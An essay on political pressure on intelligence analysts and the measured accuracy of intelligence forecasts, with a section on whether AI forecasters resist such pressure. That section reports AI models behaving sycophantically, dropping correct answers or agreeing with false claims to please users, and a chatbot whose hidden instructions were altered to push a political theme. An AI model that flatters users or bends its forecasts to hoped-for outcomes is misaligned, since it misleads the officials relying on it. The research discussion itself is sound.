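The inquiries into the Iraq estimates mostly found no political pressure on analysts. The US Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2004 that it had found no evidence that officials had tried to coerce analysts into changing their judgments on weapons. The analysts who spoke to the Robb-Silberman commission all denied that politics had altered their conclusions, and Lord Butler's committee found no sign that policy had skewed British assessments. But the Robb-Silberman commission also said that analysts had worked in an environment that "did not encourage skepticism about the conventional wisdom".

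Paul Pillar coordinated US intelligence assessments on the Middle East at the time. In *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq* (2006), he argues that asking analysts whether anyone forced them to change their findings, as the inquiries did, catches only the crudest pressure. Analysts knew that the administration was heading for war and would welcome some findings more than others. Pillar also describes officials repeatedly asking for material on links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. Each report analysts found could be accurate, but the link would look stronger as the reports accumulated because nobody was searching as hard for evidence against it. He says that no policymaker asked him for an assessment of Iraq until a year into the war, which suggests that they wanted support for a decision they had already made.

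In *Fixing the Facts* (2011), the political scientist Joshua Rovner predicts that leaders will pressure intelligence agencies when they have publicly committed to a policy and face strong opposition at home, because an official estimate can help them win the argument. He notes that US estimates of Iraq's weapons became more certain in 2002, as the White House began to make its case for war, although little new evidence had arrived.

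The timing suggests political pressure, but the attacks of September 2001 had also made analysts afraid of missing another threat. Robert Jervis doubted that politics explained much of the error, because intelligence services in countries that opposed the war made the same mistake. Officials pressed analysts hardest about Iraq's contacts with al-Qaeda, yet CIA analysts still judged that these did not amount to an established formal relationship. The Senate committee reported that the repeated questions had made analysts review their evidence more thoroughly.

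Political pressure probably did not create the belief that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but it may well have made analysts more certain, by making doubts about Curveball or the aluminium tubes seem less worth pursuing. The inquiries could not rule this out by interviewing analysts, because an analyst may not know why she stopped pursuing a doubt.

### The Venezuela memorandum

In January 2025 Stephen Miller, the White House deputy chief of staff, asked for an assessment of the gang Tren de Aragua. President Trump's administration wanted to deport suspected members under the Alien Enemies Act, which applies to citizens of a country that is at war with the United States or invading it. The administration's legal case would be much stronger if Venezuela's government was directing the gang.

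The NIC answered on 26 February that the government was not. Trump invoked the act anyway on 15 March, and *The New York Times* reported the council's view five days later. CSIS's *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request* describes what followed. On 24 March Joe Kent, Gabbard's acting chief of staff, told the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, to "rethink" the assessment by the end of the week and make it reflect "basic common sense". On 3 April Kent wrote to a group of officials that they needed to do "some rewriting" so that nobody could use the document "against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard and Trump.

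The final memorandum, dated 7 April, had more context but the same conclusion. The analysts cited the gang's decentralised structure and Venezuelan police operations against it, and they listed evidence that would change their minds, such as transfers of weapons. The FBI partly dissented. It believed that some Venezuelan officials helped gang members migrate and used them as proxies, and it expressed "medium confidence" in this view in a separate memo described by the Miami Herald. Most of the other agencies distrusted the FBI's main evidence, which came from interviews with detained migrants who had reasons to say what their questioners wanted to hear.

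In May, soon after the memorandum became public, Gabbard removed Collins and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. According to Defense One, her spokesperson said the removals were meant to end the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence. Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty* reports that another aide called the two "Biden holdovers".

Emily Harding's CSIS analysis allows that the request may have been innocent, since new interviews had come in after February and officials may properly ask analysts to look again. An official quoted in The Spokesman-Review also defended Kent against the charge of politicization. But new evidence does not explain Kent's email of 3 April, in which he worried about how opponents would use the document. The attempt to influence the analysts seems fairly clear, and so does its failure to change their main judgment. Whoever succeeded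 Collins knew about both the judgment and the dismissal.

### The damage assessment of June 2025

On 22 June 2025 US aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, and Trump announced that the attack had "obliterated" them. About a day and a half later, Defense Intelligence Agency analysts judged that the damage was limited and might have delayed Iran's programme by only a few months. When the assessment leaked, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth emphasised that the analysts had called it preliminary and "low-confidence", according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon chief* (2025).

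Hegseth was right that the low-confidence estimate of a few months' delay deserved little weight. Agencies usually need weeks to assess bomb damage, and two intelligence chiefs soon cited new reports of worse destruction. But the low confidence did not show that the delay would be longer, because new information could have moved the estimate either way. Michael McCaul, a senior Republican congressman, later put the setback at "one to two years", according to The Washington Times (2025). That is much longer than a few months but well short of obliteration.

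In August Hegseth removed Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, the agency's head. AP's *Hegseth fires general whose agency's intel assessment of U.S. strikes on Iran* noted that the assessment had angered Trump, while The Daily Beast's *Hegseth Fires General Who Told Truth About Bombing Iran* gave the reason as "loss of confidence". Hegseth also dismissed two senior naval officers that day, neither of whom worked on the assessment, so outsiders cannot be sure Hegseth fired Kruse over it. Analysts who believe he did may still be slower to send the next unwelcome early estimate. Early estimates are often the only ones available when a leader must decide whether to strike again.

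### The administration's case

The administration says that it is removing politics from intelligence. Its main example is the January 2017 assessment that Russia had interfered in the 2016 presidential election to help Trump. According to The Washington Times (2026), conservatives argue that President Obama's officials rushed the assessment and used the Steele dossier, a collection of largely unverified claims about Trump, to undermine the new president. A CIA review in 2025 also criticised the timetable, which gives the complaint about haste some support. But Gabbard went much further and alleged a "treasonous conspiracy", which the review did not support, according to Just Security's *The Acting DNI and the Intelligence Office Trump Wants*.

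In February 2026 the CIA withdrew or substantially revised 19 reports from the past decade, saying they "failed to be independent of political consideration". An advisory board had selected them from hundreds. The agency published redacted versions of three, on women in white extremist movements, pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and shortages of contraceptives during the pandemic. Even an accurate report can reflect its authors' politics in its choice of subject, but the evidence for that here is thin. Lawfare's *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics* notes that the report on extremist women dealt with supporters of two groups that Trump's own 2018 counterterrorism strategy had named.

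The administration also argues that ODNI is too big, and some members of Congress agree. Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no intelligence experience, became its acting director in June 2026. Within days he had dismissed six people and sent 45 back to their home agencies. A source told CBS News that they had no tasks or only outdated ones. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026) reports that about 200 people left between the start of June and late July. About 20 of them were from the NIC, including the senior officers for Russia, China and Europe. Pulte said he was cutting "redundant, or noncritical, personnel", but that description poorly fits the people who oversee joint estimates on Russia and China. Trump had given a more political reason, saying that the office employed people from the Biden and Obama years who "shouldn't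 be there".

Jay Clayton, who took over in August, has reversed some of this. *Trump official quietly begging employees back after brutal firings* (Lynch, 2026) reports that by November he was asking back some of the staff his predecessors had sent away. The office then had fewer than 1,000 people, about half its size in January 2025.

Critics fear that the remaining analysts will censor themselves. Julia Curlee, a former CIA analyst, argues in *What They Want to Hear* (2026) that the dismissals teach analysts that "silence is the only job security". That is plausible, but some analysts evidently kept giving Trump unwelcome judgments about Iran both before and during the 2026 war. Outsiders cannot know how many warnings other analysts chose not to write.

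### Why politicization is hard to prove

Suppose an analyst believes an attack is 40% likely but writes 55% after a call from a minister's office. Outsiders see only the 55%. She will look better than if she had been honest if the attack comes, and her forecast will still be within the range of reasonable error if it doesn't. To prove politicization, an investigator needs to know what she would have written without the call, which she may not know herself.

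The Venezuela case is unusual because the analysts finished their first version before Kent's request, so Congress can compare it with the later one. Just Security proposes requiring agencies to disclose any significant changes that political appointees make late in the process. That would help with late edits, but it would not reveal when an analyst softens her first draft.

Scored forecasts offer another test for political pressure. Suppose analysts gave a 70% chance to each of 200 judgments, half of which suited the government's policy. If 70 of the unwelcome judgments came true but only 55 of the welcome ones did, the analysts were too confident in the welcome ones. A gap at least that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. Someone would have to sort the judgments without knowing the outcomes, and the gap could still come from analysts who honestly shared the government's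 hopes. The same test could check the administration's charge by measuring whether analysts were too confident in judgments that embarrassed Trump.

### Would an AI system be immune?

An AI system has no career to protect, so it will not tone down its next forecast because Collins was dismissed. But the officials who write its instructions and choose which answers go into a report do have careers, and they can influence a model's forecasts more easily and quietly than they can pressure a person.

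Someone can give a model an order by adding a line to its standing instructions, which most readers never see. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about other things. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation to make it respond in a particular way on a political topic. Users noticed because the answers were so out of place. An instruction to distrust reports that Iran's government was stable would have been much harder to notice.

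Officials can also choose who supplies the model. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The stated aim is to prevent bias, but someone in government must decide what counts as neutral. The choice of model can affect the answers. In September 2025 the US government's AI testing centre reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models it tested. Pillar's complaint about one-sided searches also applies, because an official can give any model only the reports that favour a war.

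Models can even learn to give answers that users want to hear, because companies train them partly on people's ratings, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because it flattered users too much. The company partly blamed a new use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Researchers have measured this tendency, known as sycophancy. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) asked three models mathematical and medical questions and then disputed their answers. The models changed their answers to agree with the user in 58% of cases. Most of these changes were corrections, but in about 15% of cases a model gave up a right answer for a wrong one. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) asked models to prove theorems that had been altered to make them false. GPT-5, the best performer, went along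 with the false statement 29% of the time. Newer models may resist better, but they can't check a forecast about next month's war the way they can check a mathematical answer.

AI forecasts also move towards a number given in the prompt. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median forecast of a human crowd, and the models' accuracy improved by 17% to 28%. Moving towards the crowd's forecast was sensible because the crowd was well informed, but a model that moved the same way towards the outcome a minister hoped for would become less accurate.

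The wording of a question can also affect the forecast. In the same study, 12 models gave average probabilities above 50% to questions that resolved "yes" only about half the time, so they seemed to lean towards "yes". Such a model might give Iran's government a 60% chance of surviving the year and, asked separately, a 55% chance of falling, though the two figures should add up to 100%. An official who wants a war could then quote the 55%, while one who opposes it quotes the 60%. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) later tried 38 prompts on four models and found that most made little difference to accuracy. But a prompt can leave average accuracy unchanged and still shift the answer to the one question an official cares about.

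Asking again costs almost nothing. If a model gives slightly different answers each time, and a share q of them are high enough to suit the official, the chance of getting at least one suitable answer in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each run of a chatbot has a 10% chance of producing the forecast an official wants, twenty independent runs have an 88% chance of producing it at least once. Kent had to send emails that his colleagues could leak, but an official can run a chatbot twenty times alone in a morning. An agency can prevent this by fixing the wording and the number of runs in advance, logging every run and reporting the average.

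A major advantage of models over analysts is that an agency can run them again without the political pressure. Suppose a model puts the chance that Iran's government will fall at 30% when the question is neutral, at 45% when the user claims to expect a collapse, and at 22% when the user claims to expect survival. If neither user gave reasons, the 23-point difference directly measures sycophancy, and it would change the decision of a leader whose threshold for acting is 40%. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that models agree more with users who state a view than with users who ask a question. Having the model turn the statement into a question first reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic.

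This comparison reveals only pressure that differs between runs. If the supplier's training or a one-sided file affects all three answers, they will all be wrong in the same direction, and the agency will need scores from many resolved questions to detect the error.

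## How accurate analysts and officials are when their judgments are scored

Mandel and Irwin (2021) report in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations do not track how accurate their forecasts are, so they don't know whether their analysts tend to be too sure or too cautious. The inquiries into Cuba and Iraq can't show this, because failures prompted them. Researchers have scored successes and failures together in three sets of intelligence judgments, a long forecasting tournament and a large survey of officials. Accuracy ranged from excellent to worse than answering 50% every time.

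### Canadian forecasts

The best result comes from 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which advises the Canadian government. Between 2005 and 2011, they attached numerical probabilities to the forecasts in their internal drafts. One forecast gave a 1-in-10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war in the next six months. The office removed the numbers before sending out the reports, but Mandel recalls in the Canadian magazine Policy Options that the numbers still reminded analysts what their words were supposed to mean.

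In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts against outcomes determined by experts from outside the analysts' division. Of these forecasts, 94% were on the right side of 50%. The average Brier score was 0.074, where 0 is perfect. Someone who gave the events' overall frequency as every forecast would have scored 0.240.

The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. When they gave an event a 75% chance, it happened closer to 90% of the time. Mandel and Barnes corrected most of this with a formula that makes every forecast more extreme. If f is the original probability and a is a number greater than 1, the corrected probability is

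fᵃ/(fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

The correction worked best with a set to 2.2, which turns a forecast of 75% into 92% and one of 90% into 99%. This reduced the typical gap between the stated chances and the actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. The researchers chose a using the same forecasts they tested it on, so the correction would probably help less with new ones. They also advise other agencies to study their own forecasts before copying it.

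*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) examined 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 could be scored, and again found high accuracy and underconfidence. The accuracy may partly reflect easy questions. The reports' key judgments were as accurate as the other forecasts, which suggests otherwise, but the analysts wrote the forecasts themselves and could often leave out questions they had no idea how to answer.

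### American estimates

Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, scored 199 judgments from US National Intelligence Estimates written between 1957 and 1966 about whether other countries wanted nuclear weapons. Close to 80% were correct overall. According to the paper's online appendix, analysts were right about half the time in 1957–58 and 87% of the time from 1960 to 1966. Six of the 14 early predictions that Miller counted as certain came true, compared with 29 of 31 in the later period.

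Most of the early mistakes were false alarms, in which analysts wrongly judged that countries such as Canada, Belgium and Italy intended to get the bomb. Miller concludes that analysts improved because they learned from these failures, and the appendix tests several other explanations. The improvement had happened by 1960, before President Kennedy made the subject a priority. New spy satellites were mostly photographing countries other than the ones being judged. Analysts also didn't protect their record by becoming vaguer, since judgments too vague to score fell from about 25% of the total in the 1950s to 21% in the 1960s.

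This is fairly persuasive evidence of learning, but the 199 judgments are not independent. Many come from the same document, and a single mistaken belief about why countries want nuclear weapons could have produced a dozen errors.

A more recent set of US reports did badly. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner took 99 forecasts from reports that analysts from several agencies wrote together between 2012 and 2014. The reports expressed likelihood in words, so experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability each forecast implied. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, describes the forecasts as overconfident in some areas, underconfident in others and poorly calibrated overall.

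The errors were more consistent than that summary suggests, because events happened less often than the reports seemed to imply, whether the implied chance was high or low. When readers took a report to mean a chance of 60% to 80%, the event happened 8 times out of 24, which looks like overconfidence. When they took it to mean 20% to 40%, the event happened once in 29, which looks like underconfidence.

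The readers may have caused some of the error. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, their interpretations differed by 50 points or more. These interpretations also tended to resemble the readers' own forecasts, which they had given just before reading. So the study is better evidence of what readers understood from the reports than of what the reports' authors believed.

### The Good Judgment Project

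The Good Judgment Project's forecasts came from tournaments that avoided vague wording by asking precise questions. To keep the questions difficult, the organisers tried to exclude events that looked less than 10% or more than 90% likely. Volunteers had to give a probability for every possible outcome. They could update their forecasts at any time and saw their Brier scores on a leaderboard. The project randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, with or without training in probability that took about 45 minutes (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*).

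*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) covers three years of the tournament, with 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions. On average, people were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely, and were right 63.3% of the time. They were more overconfident when they felt nearly certain. Outcomes they called 95% likely happened 90% of the time, and those they called 100% likely happened only 84% of the time. Friedman puts the 90% figure at about 85%, using results that Mellers and colleagues published from the first two years. So when forecasters thought they had a 5% chance of being wrong, the real chance was two or three times as high, which is a large error for a leader who will act only if failure is very unlikely.

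Training and teamwork both helped. Untrained people working alone were overconfident by 4.3 percentage points, and trained people in teams by 0.7. The training taught people to check how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) found that less than an hour of this training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%.

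After the first year the project put its 60 best forecasters, the first superforecasters, into teams of their own. In the second year they beat every other group by a wide margin, whereas their scores should have fallen back towards the average if they had only been lucky. In the first week of a question, superforecasters had Brier scores of about 0.13 and trained members of ordinary teams about 0.20. These are half the figures that Mellers and colleagues report, because they use a scale that runs from 0 to 2 instead of the usual 0 to 1.

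Superforecasters also worked harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. But they were already ahead in the first week, so frequent updating can't fully explain their lead. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) found that participants did better if they scored higher on tests of cognitive ability, knew more about politics and were more open-minded.

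Oliver points out in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that the 30% advantage over US intelligence analysts is for superforecasters and ordinary volunteers combined. People often attribute it to superforecasters alone, but it doesn't show how much better they are on their own.

### Officials' quick judgments

Most people who read estimates are neither analysts nor tournament volunteers. Between 2015 and 2023, Friedman surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials at four defence colleges in Canada, Europe and the United States. They came from more than 40 NATO member and partner countries and made 63,130 judgments. In most classes, more than 90% of those invited took part, so the sample isn't limited to people who enjoy forecasting.

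Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

Statements that officials thought 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and those they thought 10% likely were true 32% of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of the officials would have done better by answering 50% to every question.

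The statements the officials believed were true more often than the ones they doubted, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge. Someone who says 90% when the real frequency is 57% has an expected Brier score of 0.354, and would improve it to 0.245 by saying 57%. Friedman calculates that 96% of the officials would have improved their scores by being less sure of every answer. A group of 775 people recruited online took the same survey as one of the classes and were about as overconfident as the officials.

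Errors of this size could lead officials to act needlessly or wait too long. If missing an attack is four times as harmful as a false alarm, a leader should act when the chance of attack is above 20%. A leader who put the chance at 10% would wait, but if attacks that officials call 10% likely happened 32% of the time, he should have acted. Most of the survey's statements were about other subjects, so the exact figures may not apply to attacks.

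The officials also tended to believe whatever statement they were judging. Friedman tested this by giving the two halves of a class opposite versions of a question. One half might estimate the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, while the other half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two halves' average answers should add up to 100%, or slightly less to allow for a tie. Across 280 such questions, the total averaged 110%, and it exceeded 100% for 244 of them.

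Friedman calls this a bias towards false positives, and suggests that people find it easier to imagine why something might be true than why it might be false. They may also tend to agree with what they are asked. The bias adds about five points to a typical answer, which is small next to the 33-point gap on the 90% judgments, but its direction matters in a crisis. Officials usually ask whether the enemy will attack, not whether it will hold back, so the bias makes an attack seem more likely. If they then ask whether their own counterattack will succeed, the bias makes success seem more likely too, so a government could overrate both the danger and its ability to deal with it.

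Friedman tested whether officials did badly because they were used to words rather than numbers by having some of them choose from a list of probability words. They were still overconfident. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time, while those they gave a "remote chance" were true 12% of the time. That difference is another sign of the bias towards believing that a statement is true. The officials did even worse on forecasts than on current facts, although the forecasting questions may have been harder.

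Friedman also tested brief training. Before starting the survey, 689 officials spent about two minutes on a page explaining that earlier participants had been far too confident, with a graph of the results. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who did not see the page, and nearly all of the improvement came from giving less extreme answers.

That is a good result for two minutes of training, but the trained officials would still have scored better by always saying 50%. They also took the survey immediately after reading the warning, so the experiment can't show whether they would remember it in a crisis a year later. The Good Judgment Project's longer training still helped people months afterwards.

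### Why the results differ

The table compares how often events happened, or statements were true, when people judged them fairly likely. The Canadian figure is an estimate based on the correction Mandel and Barnes derived.

| Judgments | Stated chance | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian intelligence forecasts, 2005–11 | 75% | About 90% |
| US nuclear estimates, 1957–58 | 75% | 35% |
| US nuclear estimates, 1960–66 | 75% | 76% |
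| US intelligence reports, 2012–14, as readers understood them | 60–80% | 33% |
| Good Judgment Project volunteers | 80% | 75% |
| Officials in Friedman's survey | 80% | 55% |

Some of these frequencies are rough, because the early nuclear figure comes from only 17 judgments and the figure for the 2012–14 reports from 24. But the difference between the Canadian analysts and Friedman's officials is far too large to be due to chance.

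One likely reason is the amount of work behind each number. A Canadian forecast went through the analyst's manager and often through colleagues and other experts. The officials in Friedman's study answered dozens of questions in one sitting and were told not to look anything up. He describes the results as a measure of intuition, and suggests that an organisation's procedures may restrain its members' overconfidence or even overcorrect it. But careful review is evidently not enough, because the US reports of 2012–14 had also been through it.

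Difficulty probably matters as well. People are usually more overconfident on hard questions, and the tournament's organisers removed easy ones. The Canadian analysts, however, were more underconfident on their harder forecasts than on their easier ones. "Harder" here is relative to the office's other forecasts, and the office's forecasts may have been easier overall than the questions in the other studies.

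Mandel and Barnes think accountability explains much of the Canadians' caution. Analysts had to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical policymakers, and they were most underconfident on the subjects that mattered most to policy. An official taking a survey has much less to lose from a wrong answer. But fear of blame won't always make a forecast more moderate. An analyst afraid of missing a nuclear weapons programme may protect herself by predicting one, and that might account for some of the false alarms of the 1950s.

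No study has varied all these factors together, so their relative importance is unknown. The best evidence is on teamwork and training, because the Good Judgment Project assigned both at random.

### What the scores leave out

Researchers can score only judgments that are clear enough to turn out right or wrong. Mandel and Barnes kept 1,514 of 3,881 judgments. A quarter of the 3,881 were explanations of events, such as why a government had fallen. Another 15% were conditional forecasts, which they did not score, although leaders often need these most. The tournament included conditional questions, but its organisers could score only the forecast for the condition that came about. If a country isn't attacked, for example, nobody learns whether its government would have survived an attack.

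A question can be clearly worded and still not measure the risk that officials care about. In September 2011, forecasters in the tournament had to estimate the chance of a deadly confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the usual frequency of such events, and lowered their estimates as the months passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. This counted as a deadly confrontation, so the answer was "yes", and trained teams scored worse on the question than untrained people working alone. A minister worried about a naval war would have learned little from either group's score.

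Grave crises are also too rare to test forecasters well. If an agency gives a 10% chance of war in each of 20 crises, and the true chance is 20% each time, there is a 21% chance that two or fewer will end in war. The agency's forecasts would then look well calibrated or too high, even though they had understated the risk by half for perhaps a generation.

Most of the relevant forecasts are secret. The nuclear estimates that Miller scored were decades old, and the Canadian results come from a single office that put numbers on its forecasts. Offices that score their forecasts may also be better than average at forecasting.

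### A human standard for AI forecasts

An official deciding whether to use an AI forecast should compare it with the judgment it would replace. The Canadian record suggests that reviewed written estimates can be very accurate, while Friedman's results suggest that a minister's hurried first impression is likely to be much less so. An AI system that is wrong fairly often could therefore be a great improvement on the minister's first impression but a poor substitute for a reviewed estimate.

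The published scores of AI systems and analysts aren't directly comparable. An AI system that scores 0.12 on tournament questions has not necessarily done worse than the Canadian analysts, who scored 0.074, because the tournament left out the easy questions. For a fair comparison, an agency would have to give both the same questions on the same day, with the same information where secrecy rules permit.

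The agency would also need to find out whether the system is overconfident or underconfident before adjusting its forecasts. The Canadian correction would turn a 90% forecast into 99%. That would have made the forecasts of Friedman's officials less accurate, because their 90% judgments were true only 57% of the time. Readers may also adjust the forecasts themselves. Friedman advises officials to treat "likely" as closer to 60% than to 90%, including when they hear it from others. This is sensible advice about a colleague's hunch, but an official who applies it to a well-calibrated AI forecast will lose useful information. If an agency corrects a system's forecasts without telling its readers, they may correct them a second time.

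Even when a forecast is accurate, its reader may be inclined to believe alarming claims. Some AI models also lean towards answering "yes", so the two biases could add up. Asking a model whether an event will happen and, separately, whether it won't, then averaging the implied probabilities, helps reduce the model's bias. If it gives a 60% chance that an army will attack and a 50% chance that it won't, the second answer implies a 50% chance of attack, and the average is 55%.

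The report can list all the main possibilities with probabilities that add up to 100%, as the tournament's website required. An official who sees "full invasion 15%, limited strikes 20%, no attack 65%" has to consider the possibility of no attack along with the two kinds of attack. Friedman similarly argues that analysts assessing Iraq's aluminium tubes could have divided the probability among centrifuges, rockets and other uses, instead of asking only how likely it was that the tubes were for centrifuges.

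A forecast should appear with the system's record, such as "Of the last 200 events this system gave about a 90% chance, 176 happened." Readers can then judge how far to trust its next 90% forecast, as long as the earlier questions were similar to the new one.

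## Experiments on analytic methods, advice and simulated crises

Scoring past forecasts shows how accurate people were, but rarely what would have made them more accurate. Experiments can test that, although intelligence agencies adopted most of their analytic methods before anyone had tested them experimentally.

### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

After the September 11 attacks and the intelligence failure over Iraq, reformers pressed US agencies to use structured analytic techniques, set procedures meant to reduce analysts' errors. The best known is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), devised by Richards Heuer of the CIA. In his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he writes that analysts tend to pick the answer they suspect is right, find evidence that fits it and stop there, although the same evidence often fits other answers.

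Suppose a country has moved tanks to its neighbour's border. In the first of ACH's eight steps, a group of analysts lists every reasonable explanation, including those without any evidence yet. Here the army may be about to attack, bluffing to win concessions, or holding an exercise. Next the analysts list the evidence, including things they would expect to see but don't. In this case, the tanks have moved, field hospitals near the border have received blood supplies, and the government has not called up its reserves.

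In the third step they put the evidence and explanations in a matrix and work across each row, asking whether that piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. In some cases Heuer suggests also adding percentages, like those below. Each is the chance of seeing that evidence if the explanation is true.

| Evidence | Attack | Bluff | Exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks at the border | Consistent (90%) | Consistent (90%) | Consistent (90%) |
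| Blood at field hospitals | Consistent (90%) | Consistent (30%) | Inconsistent (5%) |
| Reserves not called up | Inconsistent (25%) | Consistent (60%) | Consistent (90%) |

The tanks fit all three explanations equally well, so in the fourth step the analysts delete that row. In the fifth, they count the inconsistencies in each column. A bluff has none and the others have one each, so they judge a bluff most likely. They then check how much this conclusion depends on any single item. If the report about the reserves is wrong, an attack ties with a bluff. Finally, they report how likely each explanation is and list future signs that would change their minds, such as a call-up of reserves.

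The fifth step has a serious flaw because it ignores how strongly evidence supports an explanation. Blood supplies are "consistent" with both an attack and a bluff, but they are three times as likely before an attack as before a bluff. If the three explanations were equally likely beforehand, and the two remaining pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation, the analysts can multiply the percentages in each column. An attack gets 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225, a bluff 0.18 and an exercise 0.045. Dividing each by their total gives a 50% chance of an attack, 40% of a bluff and 10% of an exercise, so ACH has put the wrong explanation first.

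ACH also has no step for base rates. If 10% of such build-ups in the past were attacks, 30% bluffs and 60% exercises, the chances become 22%, 52% and 26%. A bluff is now the most likely explanation, but analysts who counted inconsistencies would have reached it by luck. Heuer, however, regards the count as only a rough ranking and tells the analyst, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision."

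### Trials with working analysts

Heuer called ACH a "proven process", and a US government handbook described it in 2009 as highly effective without citing any evidence. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports the most informative trial, in which 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation worked on an invented case. The researchers randomly chose half of them to receive a half-day of ACH training and use the method. The others could work however they liked and received the training afterwards.

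The analysts had to estimate how likely it was that a captured man came from each of four tribes. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 traits, such as speaking a certain language or being under 40, were in each tribe. They also knew which of these traits the man had. If the traits are independent within each tribe, the correct probabilities are 46% for the Conda, 31% for the Dengo, 15% for the Bango and 8% for the Acanda.

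Nine of the 25 analysts who used ACH correctly chose the Conda as the most likely tribe, as did eight of the 24 others who gave an answer. When the researchers asked for a probability for each tribe, the ACH group's answers were wrong by an average of 26 percentage points and the other group's by 21. The difference was not statistically significant. The results are compatible with ACH doing anything from reducing the average error by 2 points to increasing it by 11, so it may help slightly but is unlikely to help much.

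Both groups did badly. Giving every tribe 25% would have produced an average error of only 13.5 points. One reason is that the analysts' probabilities for the four tribes added up to far more than 100%, averaging 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other. They also neglected base rates. Only three of the ACH users took the tribes' sizes into account, compared with 13 of the others.

ACH made analysts much better at recognising which traits helped to distinguish the tribes, but this did not make their probabilities more accurate. Perhaps they noticed the useful evidence but lost most of its value when they reduced it to a few categories.

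Many of the ACH users also didn't fully follow the method. Only five relied solely on inconsistent evidence, as instructed, while 19 also counted supporting evidence. The trial is therefore a better test of ACH training than of ACH itself. An agency probably cares more about the effect of training, since it can't make analysts follow every step.

Two other experiments also gave little support for analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) tested whether ACH stops people favouring evidence for what they already believe. ACH seemed to help people without analytic experience but not experienced analysts, who were less biased to begin with. Only 24 people took part, so neither finding is secure. A later British experiment used a case adapted from the intelligence on Iraq's weapons and the version of ACH taught by the Cabinet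 Office. ACH did not significantly reduce confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which people saw the evidence, but the experiment had less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized benefit.

Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, responded to the complaint that exact percentages make these tests unrealistic. They gave 227 Canadian graduates six cases in which graffiti might be the work of a gang member or a street artist. Informants of varying reliability provided the evidence, using words such as "likely" instead of percentages. ACH users' judgments were no more consistent than the others', and both groups changed their minds too little in response to the evidence. The participants were members of the public rather than intelligence analysts, which limits the experiment's realism.

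ACH may even worsen the error that made Curveball's reports so persuasive, which was treating several reports from one source as independent evidence. Karvetski and Mandel describe an earlier experiment in which two clues always appeared together, so the second added no information. ACH users tended to count both in full, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap easier to see. A matrix with one row per report has no obvious place to note that two reports came from the same source.

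### Averaging and correcting judgments

The researchers also tried improving the 50 analysts' probabilities after the analysts had finished. For example, if an analyst gave four tribes 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, subtracting five points from each would bring the total from 120% to 100%. Such corrections reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9, and averaging the answers of just three analysts provided much of the benefit.

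Some of that gain does not depend on expertise, because averaging pulls extreme answers towards the middle. It reduced the error of randomly generated answers by a similar amount. However, averaging more analysts' answers also improved the ranking of the tribes, which did not happen with the random answers, so the analysts did have some knowledge worth pooling.

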